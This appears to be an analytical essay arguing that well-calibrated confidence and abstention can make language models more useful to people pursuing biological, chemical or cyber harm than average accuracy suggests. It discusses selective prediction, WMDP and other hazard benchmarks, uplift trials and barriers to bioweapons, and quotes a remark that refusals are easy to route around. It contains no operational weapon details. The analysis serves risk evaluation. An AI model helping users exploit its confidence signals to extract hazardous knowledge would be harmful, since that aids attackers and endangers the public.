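# Calibration and abstention as amplifiers of hazardous AI capability

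## Accuracy, confidence and the answers a user can discard

Large language models answer questions on almost any technical subject, and some of the answers are wrong. Developers usually summarize how often with accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right. Accuracy doesn't measure whether anyone can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Many models now give some indication of this by attaching a probability to the answer, hedging the wording, or answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. Researchers have worked on making these signs reliable mainly for people in medicine, law and finance who act on a model's output. But a person who wants help with a weapon or a cyberattack can read the same signs, and if they can discard the wrong answers, a model may be more useful to them than its accuracy suggests.

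In an invented example, two models, A and B, each answer 60 of the same 100 questions correctly. Nothing about model A's answers helps a user tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Model B marks 50 of its answers as reliable, and 48 of those are right. It leaves the other 50 unmarked, and 12 of those are right. A test that reports average accuracy gives both models the same score.

The risk to a user differs greatly between the two models. Someone who acts on an answer from Model A runs a 40% risk of error and can lower it only by checking an outside source. Acting only on Model B's marked answers reduces the risk to 4%. However, the user then discards half of the answers, 12 of them correct and 38 wrong, and cannot choose which questions go unanswered. If the most important question is among the unmarked fifty, Model B is worse than Model A, because its unmarked answers are right only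 24% of the time.

### Coverage, risk and the curve between them

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, set out the usual definitions as they apply to language models. Every answer carries a confidence score. The user, or a program acting for the user, picks a threshold, keeps the answers at or above it and discards the rest. Suppose that out of N answers the user keeps k, and that w of the kept answers are wrong. Then:

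- coverage = k / N
- selective risk = w / k
- selective accuracy = 1 − w / k

Keeping only Model B's marked answers gives k = 50 and w = 2, so coverage is 0.50, selective risk is 0.04 and selective accuracy is 0.96. Keeping all its answers gives k = 100 and w = 40, so coverage is 1 and selective risk is 0.40. These are two points on Model B's risk-coverage curve, which plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Model A's curve is flat. If a user discards half of its answers at random, on average 40% of the rest are still wrong. The two curves meet at full coverage, where average accuracy is measured.

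The area under the curve (AURC) compresses the whole line into one number, with lower values better. To compute it, rank the answers from most to least confident and let R(i) be the share of errors among the top i:

- AURC = [R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)] / N

Model A has an AURC of 0.40. Model B's is about 0.15, if ties within its marked and unmarked groups fall in random order. No model with 40 errors can score zero, because those errors are counted as coverage approaches 1. Even a model that ranked all 60 right answers above all 40 wrong ones would score about 0.095. Luo and colleagues also give an equivalent form of the sum in which each error appears once, with a weight that depends on its rank. AURC mostly measures confident mistakes, because with 100 answers, an error in the most confident position weighs roughly 500 times as much as an error in the least confident one.

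A single area can still hide what matters to a particular user. Somebody who needs only a few dependable answers cares about the left end of the curve, where coverage is low, and curves can cross. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares several ways of training models to report confidence. On programming problems, one of the rival methods made fewer errors at very low coverage, while the paper's own method had the lowest error rate at higher coverage. The paper also points to a practical limit on filtering, which is that confidence stated in words tends to cluster on a few values. On the mathematics problems, this left between 15 and 22 usable thresholds, against 372 for a score read out from the model by a trained component. Model B is an extreme case, with one mark and so only one possible threshold.

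### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can have either property without the other, but people often conflate them by using "well calibrated" to mean that a model's confidence indicates when it is wrong.

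The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

- ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / N) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) expresses AUROC in a formula as the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with a tie counting as one half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

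If Model A attaches a confidence of 60% to every answer, all 100 answers fall into one bin. Average confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 60%, so ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5 and the confidence score can't help a user filter out wrong answers.

For Model B there are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. In 1,824 of them, the right answer has the mark and the wrong one lacks it. In 24 pairs the order is reversed, and the other 552 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives (1,824 + 276) / 2,400 = 0.875. This calculation does not use the percentages that Model B prints beside its answers. Model B could print 96% on marked answers and 24% on unmarked ones, which would be exactly right, or 99% and 85%, which would be far too high for the unmarked half. Both cases give the same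 ranking and the same risk-coverage curve.

| Model and stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Selective accuracy at 50% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 60% on everything | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Model B, 96% marked and 24% unmarked | 0 | 0.875 | 96% |
| Model B, 99% marked and 85% unmarked | 0.32 | 0.875 | 96% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for selective prediction, and the table supports this. But calibration does help a user choose a threshold. With perfectly calibrated scores, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among the kept answers below 20%, and the user knows this without checking any of them. The overconfident version of Model B scores every answer at 85% or higher, so a user who trusted its scores would keep all 100 answers, 40 of which are wrong.

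That protection is weak because users can correct for bad calibration. A user who grades a modest sample of answers at each confidence level can learn that "85%" means about 24% and set the threshold accordingly. This doesn't work for Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence, which leaves the user no way to sort them. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies this idea in an auditing method that uses stated confidence only to split a model's answers into groups, then measures accuracy on a sample from each group. Results from current models on two hard general-knowledge tests, one of them with images, motivate this approach. Higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy, but all eight models were overconfident on average on the image test. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated on the text-only test, had an average confidence about 10 points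 above its accuracy on the image test, and the largest gap among the eight was almost 60 points.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report the opposite failure, getting the average right and the individual cases wrong, in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One version of a four-billion-parameter model chose to attempt 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems, almost exactly the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right. Attempting every problem would have done slightly better, at 81.8%. A version trained by reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

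Both measures can mislead. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, note that ECE changes with the width of the bins and is less reliable when most answers fall into a few of them. With a single bin, any model whose average confidence equals its accuracy has an ECE of zero, however poorly its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, point out in their own results that pooling questions from easy and hard subjects inflates AUROC, because a model can then score well partly by being more confident on the easy subjects. That doesn't help a user whose questions are all in one subject. AUROC also doesn't measure how many answers are right, so a model with five right answers in a hundred can have an excellent AUROC and still be of very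 little use.

### From Chow's reject option to language models

Chow asked in 1957 when a machine that reads characters should reject a character instead of guessing, and in 1970 he derived the general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. The core of the reasoning is to assign a penalty of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and d to a rejection, then choose the option with the lower average penalty. An answer with probability p of being right has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the machine should answer when 1 − p is less than d and reject otherwise. If the penalty for an error is ten times the penalty for a rejection, d is 0.1 and the machine should answer only when p is above 0.9.

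Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost, so it needs the probability to be accurate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) observes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the underlying probabilities, which is rarely available in real problems, and cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which the rule performed badly when the estimates were far off. Ranking answers and cutting the list at some point does not depend on calibration in this way.

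The modern vocabulary comes largely from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They split the system into a classifier, which produces answers, and a selection function, which decides whether to release them, and defined coverage and risk for the pair. Earlier work had mostly added a reject option to particular learning methods, whereas El-Yaniv and Wiener studied which combinations of risk and coverage any method could achieve. For problems without noise and with a finite set of candidate rules, they proved that a learner can guarantee zero errors and still answer a guaranteed share of questions, by answering only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. With infinitely many candidate rules, the guarantee fails in general. For linear classifiers, a common family, they constructed a case where any learner that must make zero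 errors has to reject everything. Eliminating the last few errors can therefore greatly reduce coverage. Model B's user faces a crude version of this problem, because two of the fifty marked answers are wrong and the user can remove them only by discarding all fifty.

Language models changed the source of the confidence score more than the mathematics. The score may be a probability that the model writes out, a quantity computed from its internal activations, or the agreement among repeated answers. Developers can now train models directly for good selection. Luo and colleagues reward a model during training according to a version of AURC, and report a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than from training for accuracy or calibration. Their method is intended for fields such as finance, healthcare and law, where the system can pass a discarded question to a human expert.

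### Abstention and refusal

A model may decline to answer for quite different reasons, and the literature often uses one name for all of them. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and recognises three grounds for it: the query may be unanswerable, for instance because it is ambiguous; the model may lack confidence in its answer; or the query or the answer may conflict with human values, such as safety. The survey's framework scores each ground separately and then combines the scores into one decision. Some of the work in the honesty survey likewise measures how often a model admits ignorance but calls the result a "refusal rate".

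The broad definition of abstention is convenient for chatbot designers, but it combines two behaviours with opposite effects on hazard. Abstention in the narrower sense means declining because the answer is likely to be wrong, which removes a probable error and raises selective accuracy, the accuracy of the answers that remain. Refusal means declining because somebody has judged the request harmful, and it may withhold a correct answer.

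A count of declined questions doesn't distinguish refusals from abstentions. Suppose a model declines 40 of 100 questions on a sensitive subject. If all 40 are refusals, the model may well have the knowledge, and the protection lasts only as long as the refusal training does. If all 40 are abstentions, the knowledge is probably missing, but the model has shown the user which 60 answers are more likely to be right.

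### What the tests of dangerous capability contain

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help somebody cause serious harm, for example through biological or chemical weapons or attacks on computer systems. AI developers and government institutes run these evaluations. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes most of those in use at the time as private, manual and specific to a few scenarios, which made it hard for outsiders to study the results or to conclude much from a low score.

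The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test made up of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The WMDP paper lists 4,157 questions, but the sets that Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used in September 2026 contain 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. WMDP is also meant for testing unlearning, the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model after training.

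WMDP is called a proxy because it correlates with dangerous knowledge but is meant not to contain it. A public list of dangerous questions with their answers would itself be a hazard, so Li and colleagues collected questions on knowledge that precedes, is close to or forms part of the dangerous kind, and removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

LAB-Bench, the Language Agent Biology Benchmark of 2024, tests ordinary laboratory science. Its successor, *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), describes the original as covering literature retrieval, reading figures and tables, database access, troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and several kinds of molecular biology task. LAB-Bench also used multiple choice, for ease of grading. Models have since come close to the maximum score or passed human scores on several parts, and the successor relies largely on open answers and more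 realistic tasks. A high score on LAB-Bench is a sign of a useful research assistant, whereas Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares stress that a high score on WMDP is nothing to boast about. Neither benchmark tests whether a model recognises dangerous requests, so neither measures refusal.

Some users of LAB-Bench already report coverage separately, and at least one result resembles the hundred-answer example on a smaller scale. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, access to a library of life-science sources. Accuracy barely changed, but the model answered fewer questions and got a larger share of those right. The comparison is slightly inexact because the runs with the library used only the public part of the benchmark, about 80% of it.

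Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. They do not conclude that a model with a high score is necessarily unsafe, since it may be unable to reason from separate facts to the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

Two models with the same low score can differ in whether a user can get dependable answers from them. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that had learned 20 answers and guessed blindly at the other 80 would get about 40 right. A model with a faint hunch on every question could also get 40 right. If confidence scores separated the first model's 20 learned answers from its guesses, a user could pick out a small set of dependable answers from that model but not from the second.

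## The case that average accuracy understates the danger

A small set of dependable answers is worth most to somebody whose project fails if one fact is wrong. The argument that average accuracy understates the danger begins with projects of that kind:

1. Some harmful projects depend on precise facts.
2. In such a project, one undetected error can ruin the whole attempt.
3. If a model reliably signals which of its answers are right, a user can act on those and look elsewhere for the rest.
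4. Models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in how good this signal is.
5. Therefore the hazard depends on the whole risk-coverage curve, and average accuracy describes only the end of it where the user keeps every answer.

A limited literature search found no full statement of this argument, but it did not cover the system cards that developers publish with their models. The argument's five steps combine decision theory with work on evaluating models, and parts of them have already been published.

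*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) makes the third step for benign uses. A system that signals its uncertainty reliably is usable with abstention even if it is often wrong, while one with uninformative confidence has no safe operating point. That reasoning does not depend on the user's aims. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares measured selective accuracy on WMDP and concluded that a single accuracy figure does not show when a model's predictions deserve trust, but their interest was reliability and they drew no conclusion about misuse. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) has a passage headed "Dual-Use of Calibration", but it describes a different risk, that attackers could use confidence scores to find where a model is most vulnerable.

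The nearest published statement of this argument concerns novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tests whether people without training do better on biology tasks with language models than with the internet alone. In a post about the study, Scale AI, where several of the researchers work, describes outright refusals as "easy to identify and route around" and suggests that plausible but incorrect answers to high-risk queries may be a better deterrent. If so, a model that reliably marked its incorrect answers would remove the deterrent. That inference goes beyond Scale AI's suggestion, which is tentative.

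### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The third step rests on a result from mathematical statistics. An experiment here is any observation whose outcome depends on an unknown state of the world. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) calls experiment α more informative than experiment β if, in every decision problem, a person using α can attain any expected loss attainable with β.

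Nobody can check every possible decision problem, so Blackwell looked for a condition on the experiments alone. Suppose somebody who has seen only the outcome of α can use a random device to produce a substitute for the outcome of β, with the same distribution as β's actual outcome in every state of the world. Statisticians now call β a garbling of α. Blackwell proved that α is then more informative than β. In 1951 he could prove the converse only for problems with two possible states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credits Sherman and Stein with proving the equivalence for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and removes that restriction.

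For a user of a language model, α is a set of answers with confidence labels and β is the same answers without them. The user can turn α into β without a random device, by covering the labels. The labels cannot hurt, because someone who sees them can ignore them and follow the best plan available to someone who sees only the answers. Their own best plan is therefore at least as good. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives the general result that, for any rule based on the poorer signal, some rule based on the richer one has the same expected utility.

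This holds for any user who knows how reliable the marks are and acts on them rationally. It is consistent with the earlier point that Model B is worse than Model A for a user whose most important question is among the unmarked fifty, because Blackwell's result compares the same answers with and without marks and averages over all the questions before the user knows which answers are marked. A user who sees no mark learns that the answer is less reliable, but it would have been just as unreliable if no answers were marked.

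The theorem also supports the fifth step. Any single answer is either right or wrong, and for two-state cases like this, Blackwell's 1953 paper reduces the comparison to two kinds of error, which here are keeping a wrong answer and discarding a right one. If two models have the same accuracy and one's risk-coverage curve is nowhere above the other's, it follows that its labels are at least as valuable to every user who decides answer by answer. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on how bad a mistake is for the user. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ordering as partial, meaning that some pairs of experiments have no overall winner.

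### What the labels are worth to a user

Blackwell's result doesn't show how much the labels help. Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, provided a measure for this, using the example of a construction company that is bidding for a contract and could pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The most it should pay is the difference between two expected profits:

- value of information = expected utility of the best decision with the information − expected utility of the best decision without it

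The value is never negative, again because the company can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the company would submit the same bid whatever it learned.

To apply this to labels, suppose that a user gains 1 unit by acting on a right answer, loses L units by acting on a wrong one, and gains or loses nothing by leaving an answer alone. Acting is worthwhile if the probability p that the answer is right satisfies:

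- p > L / (1 + L)

This is Chow's rule with different units. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) derives a general form of the threshold and uses it to criticise ECE, which stays the same however harmful an error is. The table applies the threshold to 100 answers with labels as informative as Model B's.

| Loss from a wrong answer (L) | Confidence needed to act | Answers acted on without labels | Answers acted on with labels | Value of the labels |
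|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 17% | 100 (60 right) | 100 (60 right) | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 (60 right) | 50 (48 right) | 26 |
| 4 | 80% | none | 50 (48 right) | 40 |
| 30 | 97% | none | none | 0 |

When L is 4, acting on every answer would bring 60 − 160 = −100, so a user without labels does nothing. A user with labels acts on the marked half and gains 48 − 8 = 40. The labels have no value when L is very low or very high. When L is close to zero, the user acts on every answer anyway. When L is 30, the two errors among the marked answers lose 60, more than the 48 gained from the correct ones, so the user would need better labels than Model B's.

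The argument depends on cases like the one where L is 4, in which errors would have deterred the user and the labels remove most of that deterrent. When L is 1, the labels can reduce harm to other people even though they raise the user's net gain from 20 to 46, because the user acts on 48 right answers instead of 60. This holds if every right answer the user acts on harms somebody and the user doesn't find the other 12 elsewhere.

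Blackwell's theorem is about the user's interests, so it implies danger to others only if wrong answers would otherwise have stopped the user or spoiled the attempt. The first two premises establish this for projects that a single error would ruin, but not for harm done through many separate attempts, such as fraudulent messages, where each success counts by itself and a failure barely sets the user back.

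### The information in "I don't know"

When a model abstains, the user still learns something. Suppose that on some questions a model has no idea and, instead of admitting it, guesses at random in the same tone as its other answers. A user who was told "I don't know" could make an equally good guess by choosing an answer at random. The guessing model's output is therefore a garbling, or noisier version, of the abstaining model's output, which is at least as valuable to every rational user. As *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) explains, adding noise to a signal can lower expected utility but cannot raise it in any decision problem.

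This depends on the guess being pure noise. A guess that is right a quarter of the time on an open question narrows the search in a way that random choice cannot. A model that replaces such guesses with "I don't know" withholds useful information, so neither policy is better for every user. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a related pattern on questions that it classes as unknowable. The models tended to state 25% confidence, the test's floor for "I don't know", even where they were right far more often. A user who discarded those answers would have lost many correct ones. The most informative reply is a guess with an honest statement of confidence, because a user who wants an abstention can ignore the guess.

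A model that leaves blanks instead of guessing is especially useful in a project that needs several facts. Suppose a project needs ten, and the model gets seven right and three wrong. Even a user who knows that exactly three are wrong faces 120 possible sets of three, and may have to check almost every answer to find them. If the model leaves those three blank, the user has three facts to look for and doesn't need to check the other seven. The seven correct answers are the same in both cases, but they are much more useful when the gaps are marked. In practice some of the seven would also be doubtful, and small risks of error add up over many steps. How much effort the user saves also depends on how hard the answers are to check.

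Designers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, use the gaps a model flags in its knowledge in the same way for ordinary work. The taxonomy in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists two responses for an agent whose knowledge of a required fact is missing or outdated. The agent can look the fact up (retrieval) or pass the decision to someone else (deferral).

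### Where the premises can fail

The evidence for the first two premises is thin. HZI's *Ai Hallucination*, a guidance page from a German centre for infection research, warns that in microbiology a confident fabrication can do more harm than no answer. *Bio hazards*, an anonymously reposted press article, quotes Joe Torres, co-author of a laboratory trial with novices, as saying that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and adds that this doomed the users' efforts. Neither source measures how often a single error is enough to cause failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues more broadly that overconfident, plausible falsehoods make a model less useful, which presumably applies to malicious users too. Labels matter less, however, if a project can tolerate approximate facts or if its errors show up early enough to correct.

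There is better evidence that models with equal accuracy can differ in how well their confidence indicates which answers are correct. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) contains a real counterpart to Models A and B. It cut down a set of test questions until GPT-3 and DPR-BERT, a supervised question-answering system, had the same accuracy on what remained. DPR-BERT's most confident answers were still much more accurate than GPT-3's. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, reported accuracy on the most confident share of answers as a separate measure, and found that many models could rank examples by difficulty even when their stated probabilities were wrong. The distinction persists in recent models. Of the fifteen in *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best confidence scores.

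The third premise fails if the labels are uninformative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's average stated confidence was 98.8%, but its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.471). About 68% of its factual answers were wrong despite high confidence. Such labels will usually mislead a user who believes them and are no help to one who understands them. The result covers only confidence the model states in words, because the device does not give access to the model's internal probabilities.

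Informative labels can also mislead a user who takes them at face value. When L is 4, a user who believes the overconfident version of Model B acts on all 100 answers and loses 100 units, whereas without labels they would not have acted on any. Blackwell's guarantee doesn't apply here because the user is wrong about what the labels mean.

Underconfidence can cause the opposite mistake. Subramani and colleagues describe a hypothetical estimator that assigns 75% confidence to every right answer and 25% to every wrong one. A user who requires 90% confidence would never act, even though the scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Users can correct either mistake by grading a sample of answers, but only if they have questions with known answers that resemble the ones they need answered. Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares caution that a confidence threshold chosen on one set of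 questions may not carry over to another.

Even a user who reads good labels correctly may be unable to find the missing facts. If no accessible book, database or expert can supply the three missing facts in the ten-fact project, the project still fails. The labels have then saved the user a wasted attempt, which adds no danger for anyone else unless the user puts the time saved into a more promising plan. If the missing facts are easy to find, the user may not have needed the model for them. The labels add most when the model supplies facts that are hard to get elsewhere and the user can fill the gaps.

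## The case that errors and practical obstacles still protect

Both conditions may rarely hold. The answers a model marks as reliable may be the ones any search engine would supply, and a user who has every fact may still lack the skill, materials or organisation to use them. A user without training may also misread the marks. Each objection has a reply, and an experiment could settle much of each dispute.

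### Skill, materials and organisation

Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing a task and cannot easily put into words, such as how healthy cells look. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that biological weapons are difficult, slow and expensive to develop, and that the results rarely match the investment. Her earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), argues that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail. Her work offers an answer to a question that Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, reports lecture audiences almost always ask: if making such a weapon is so easy, why has nobody carried out a large-scale attack?

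Some of her evidence comes from interviews with scientists who worked in the American and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes how one Soviet institute sent another about 400 pages of documentation for a weapon it had designed, along with a sample. The second institute tried for two years to reproduce the work and failed. The designers then came to help in person, but it took three more years to make a version, which still differed from the original.

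Confidence labels would not have helped the second institute much, because the documents were mainly incomplete rather than wrong. Labels might have helped in another case from the same interview. Soviet physicists obtained American bomb-design information through the spy Klaus Fuchs, but had to repeat the calculations they had hoped to skip, partly to check the information and partly to make it work in their own setting. Reliable labels might have saved them some of the checking, but none of the adaptation.

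Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, discuss the book with its author, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who blames political interference, secrecy and divided teams for much of the waste in the Soviet programme. Secrecy is a particular handicap because it hampers the sharing of know-how and a covert group cannot avoid it. But her argument covers only weapons that can cause mass casualties, not cruder and more localised attacks. She also warns against relying on the obstacles, since "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another."

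The argument is much weaker for cyberattacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that cyber operations take place entirely online, whereas progress in the life sciences generally requires access to materials and laboratories.

Tests of dangerous biological capability mostly leave these obstacles out. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed eight AI developers' evaluations for Epoch AI, a research organisation. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, parts of LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about troubleshooting laboratory work and often draws on tacit knowledge. Ho and Berg consider the virology test by far the most informative.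 They compare many WMDP questions to a science quiz. They also note that one part of LAB-Bench asks models to spot errors inserted into published protocols, although a real user could look up the correct version. By June 2025, models were close to the maximum score on WMDP and LAB-Bench but not on the virology test.

Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg find low scores more informative than high ones. Written questions can cover tacit knowledge that experts can put into words, but not manual skill, and they barely test whether someone could get access to a laboratory. A risk-coverage curve drawn from such questions can therefore show that a user could pick out the correct answers, but not that the user could put them into practice.

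Ho and Berg also have doubts about the sceptics' case. They suspect that it overstates the importance of manual skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it well above the other bottlenecks, and they note that many people already have access to laboratories. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further, arguing that language models can put into words the elements that make technical projects succeed, and that assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that models may be lowering the expertise barrier, although their evidence comes only from work at a computer.

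There is also a more general reply, which is that obstacles multiply. A project succeeds only if it overcomes all of them, so:

- chance of success = chance of having the knowledge × chance of overcoming everything else, given the knowledge

If everything else stays the same, doubling the first factor doubles the product, however small the second factor is. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of user.

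| User | Chance of having the knowledge, without and with a model | Chance of overcoming everything else | Chance of success, without and with a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working alone | 10% and 50% | 0.1% | 0.01% and 0.05% |
| Trained group with a laboratory | 50% and 80% | 20% | 10% and 16% |
| Established specialist programme | 95% and 97% | 50% | 47.5% and 48.5% |

The novice's chance rises fivefold but stays tiny, as the sceptics argue. The specialists gain little because they already knew almost everything. The trained group gains most because it has the skills and equipment but lacks some of the knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) likewise argues that organised groups can turn information into capability by pooling skills and infrastructure, while people acting alone remain limited by their expertise and by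 the physical work. The danger a model adds then depends on how many such groups exist and want to do harm.

A trial could test this by recruiting people with different levels of training, giving some of them a model, and scoring each stage of the work separately. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring information, planning, troubleshooting, physical execution and recovery from failure. If trained participants with a working laboratory made better plans with the model but completed no more tasks, lack of knowledge would not be what limited them. A trial with novices alone cannot show this. Ho and Berg add that laboratory trials can overstate uplift if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and understate it if they allow too little time.

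### Confident answers and public facts

Even when missing knowledge holds a user back, filtering a model's answers by confidence may keep the less useful ones. Models learn common facts best, so their most confident answers may be ones the user could already find with a search engine.

Forty-eight of Model B's 60 right answers are marked. Suppose 12 of the 60 are hard to find elsewhere, and only 3 of those 12 are marked. The marked answers are still 96% accurate, but a user who keeps only those loses 9 of the 12 facts that would have given uplift.

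Research from before 2025 supports the premise. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately as the count rose, and the evidence pointed to a causal link. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that the accuracy of GPT-4 and other models of the time fell steadily from popular subjects to rare ones.

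Kalai and Vempala gave a theoretical reason for models' errors in 2024, which *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) sets out. A model can work out facts that follow from rules, but it can learn arbitrary facts, such as a person's date of birth, only from examples. For arbitrary facts, a calibrated model must produce false statements at least about as often as facts seen only once occur in its training data. If facts seen only once made up a fifth of the data, roughly a fifth or more of the model's statements about arbitrary facts would be false. "Calibrated" here describes how often the model produces different statements, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. The result therefore predicts errors on rare facts, but it does not rule out a model that marks those errors.

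Newer work still finds this link. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reports that recall across 16 models rises with both model size and topic frequency. The paper estimates frequency from counts of academic publications because the training data were unavailable, and it does not test procedural knowledge. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare and specialised knowledge have persisted while average performance improved.

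However, the best models now store most rare facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts (those from the most-visited pages) and 94.5% of the rare ones (those from the least-visited). Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. With reasoning, these figures rose to about 96% and 83%.

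A user might therefore get many rare facts from a recent model. But even the rare facts in this test were on Wikipedia, where anybody could look them up. Calderon and colleagues also measured recall, not confidence.

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) measured the confidence of six models, all small or old by current standards, on questions about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players. Correct answers mostly involved well-known names and well-documented links, and had high confidence, as the objection predicts. But on films and songs, wrong answers also tended to have higher confidence if they were popular or often appeared alongside the subject of the question. Filtering these answers by confidence would therefore keep some plausible mistakes along with the well-known facts.

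Some evidence suggests that models have also learned things that are hard to look up. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on an unpublished multiple-choice test, whose writers tried to include only questions that require working in the field or hands-on experience of a procedure. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for PhD-level experts, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, however, and Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise an answer that they could not recall. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concluded that newer models could surface information that experts struggle to find online, but that their practical use to novices was uncertain.

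Even if every confident answer is public, gathering scattered facts takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that information relevant to weapons is already online, but finds that AI lets novices locate it and put it in context faster than they could by searching. Labels reduce the work further, because a user who trusts Model B's marks only has to look up 50 answers instead of 100. This help matters less to a determined group with months to spare than to somebody who doesn't know what to search for and might never find the facts.

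To test whether a model's confident answers are mostly public, researchers could time how long people take to find each answer online, then draw separate risk-coverage curves for questions whose answers are easy to find and those whose answers are hard to find. If few answers to the hard questions passed a strict confidence threshold, or if those that passed were often wrong, filtering would give a user little beyond what a search engine provides. A single curve for all the questions would hide the difference between the two groups, just as pooling easy and hard subjects inflates AUROC.

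*LUMOS* (2026) uses a more direct method. It counts exactly how often names appear in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and compares common names with names that appear only once. Researchers could use such counts to check whether the model's most confident correct answers are nearly all common ones. To measure the value of assembly, they would need to compare how long people take to collect a complete set of public facts with a labelled model and with a search engine.

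### Users who cannot judge the signals

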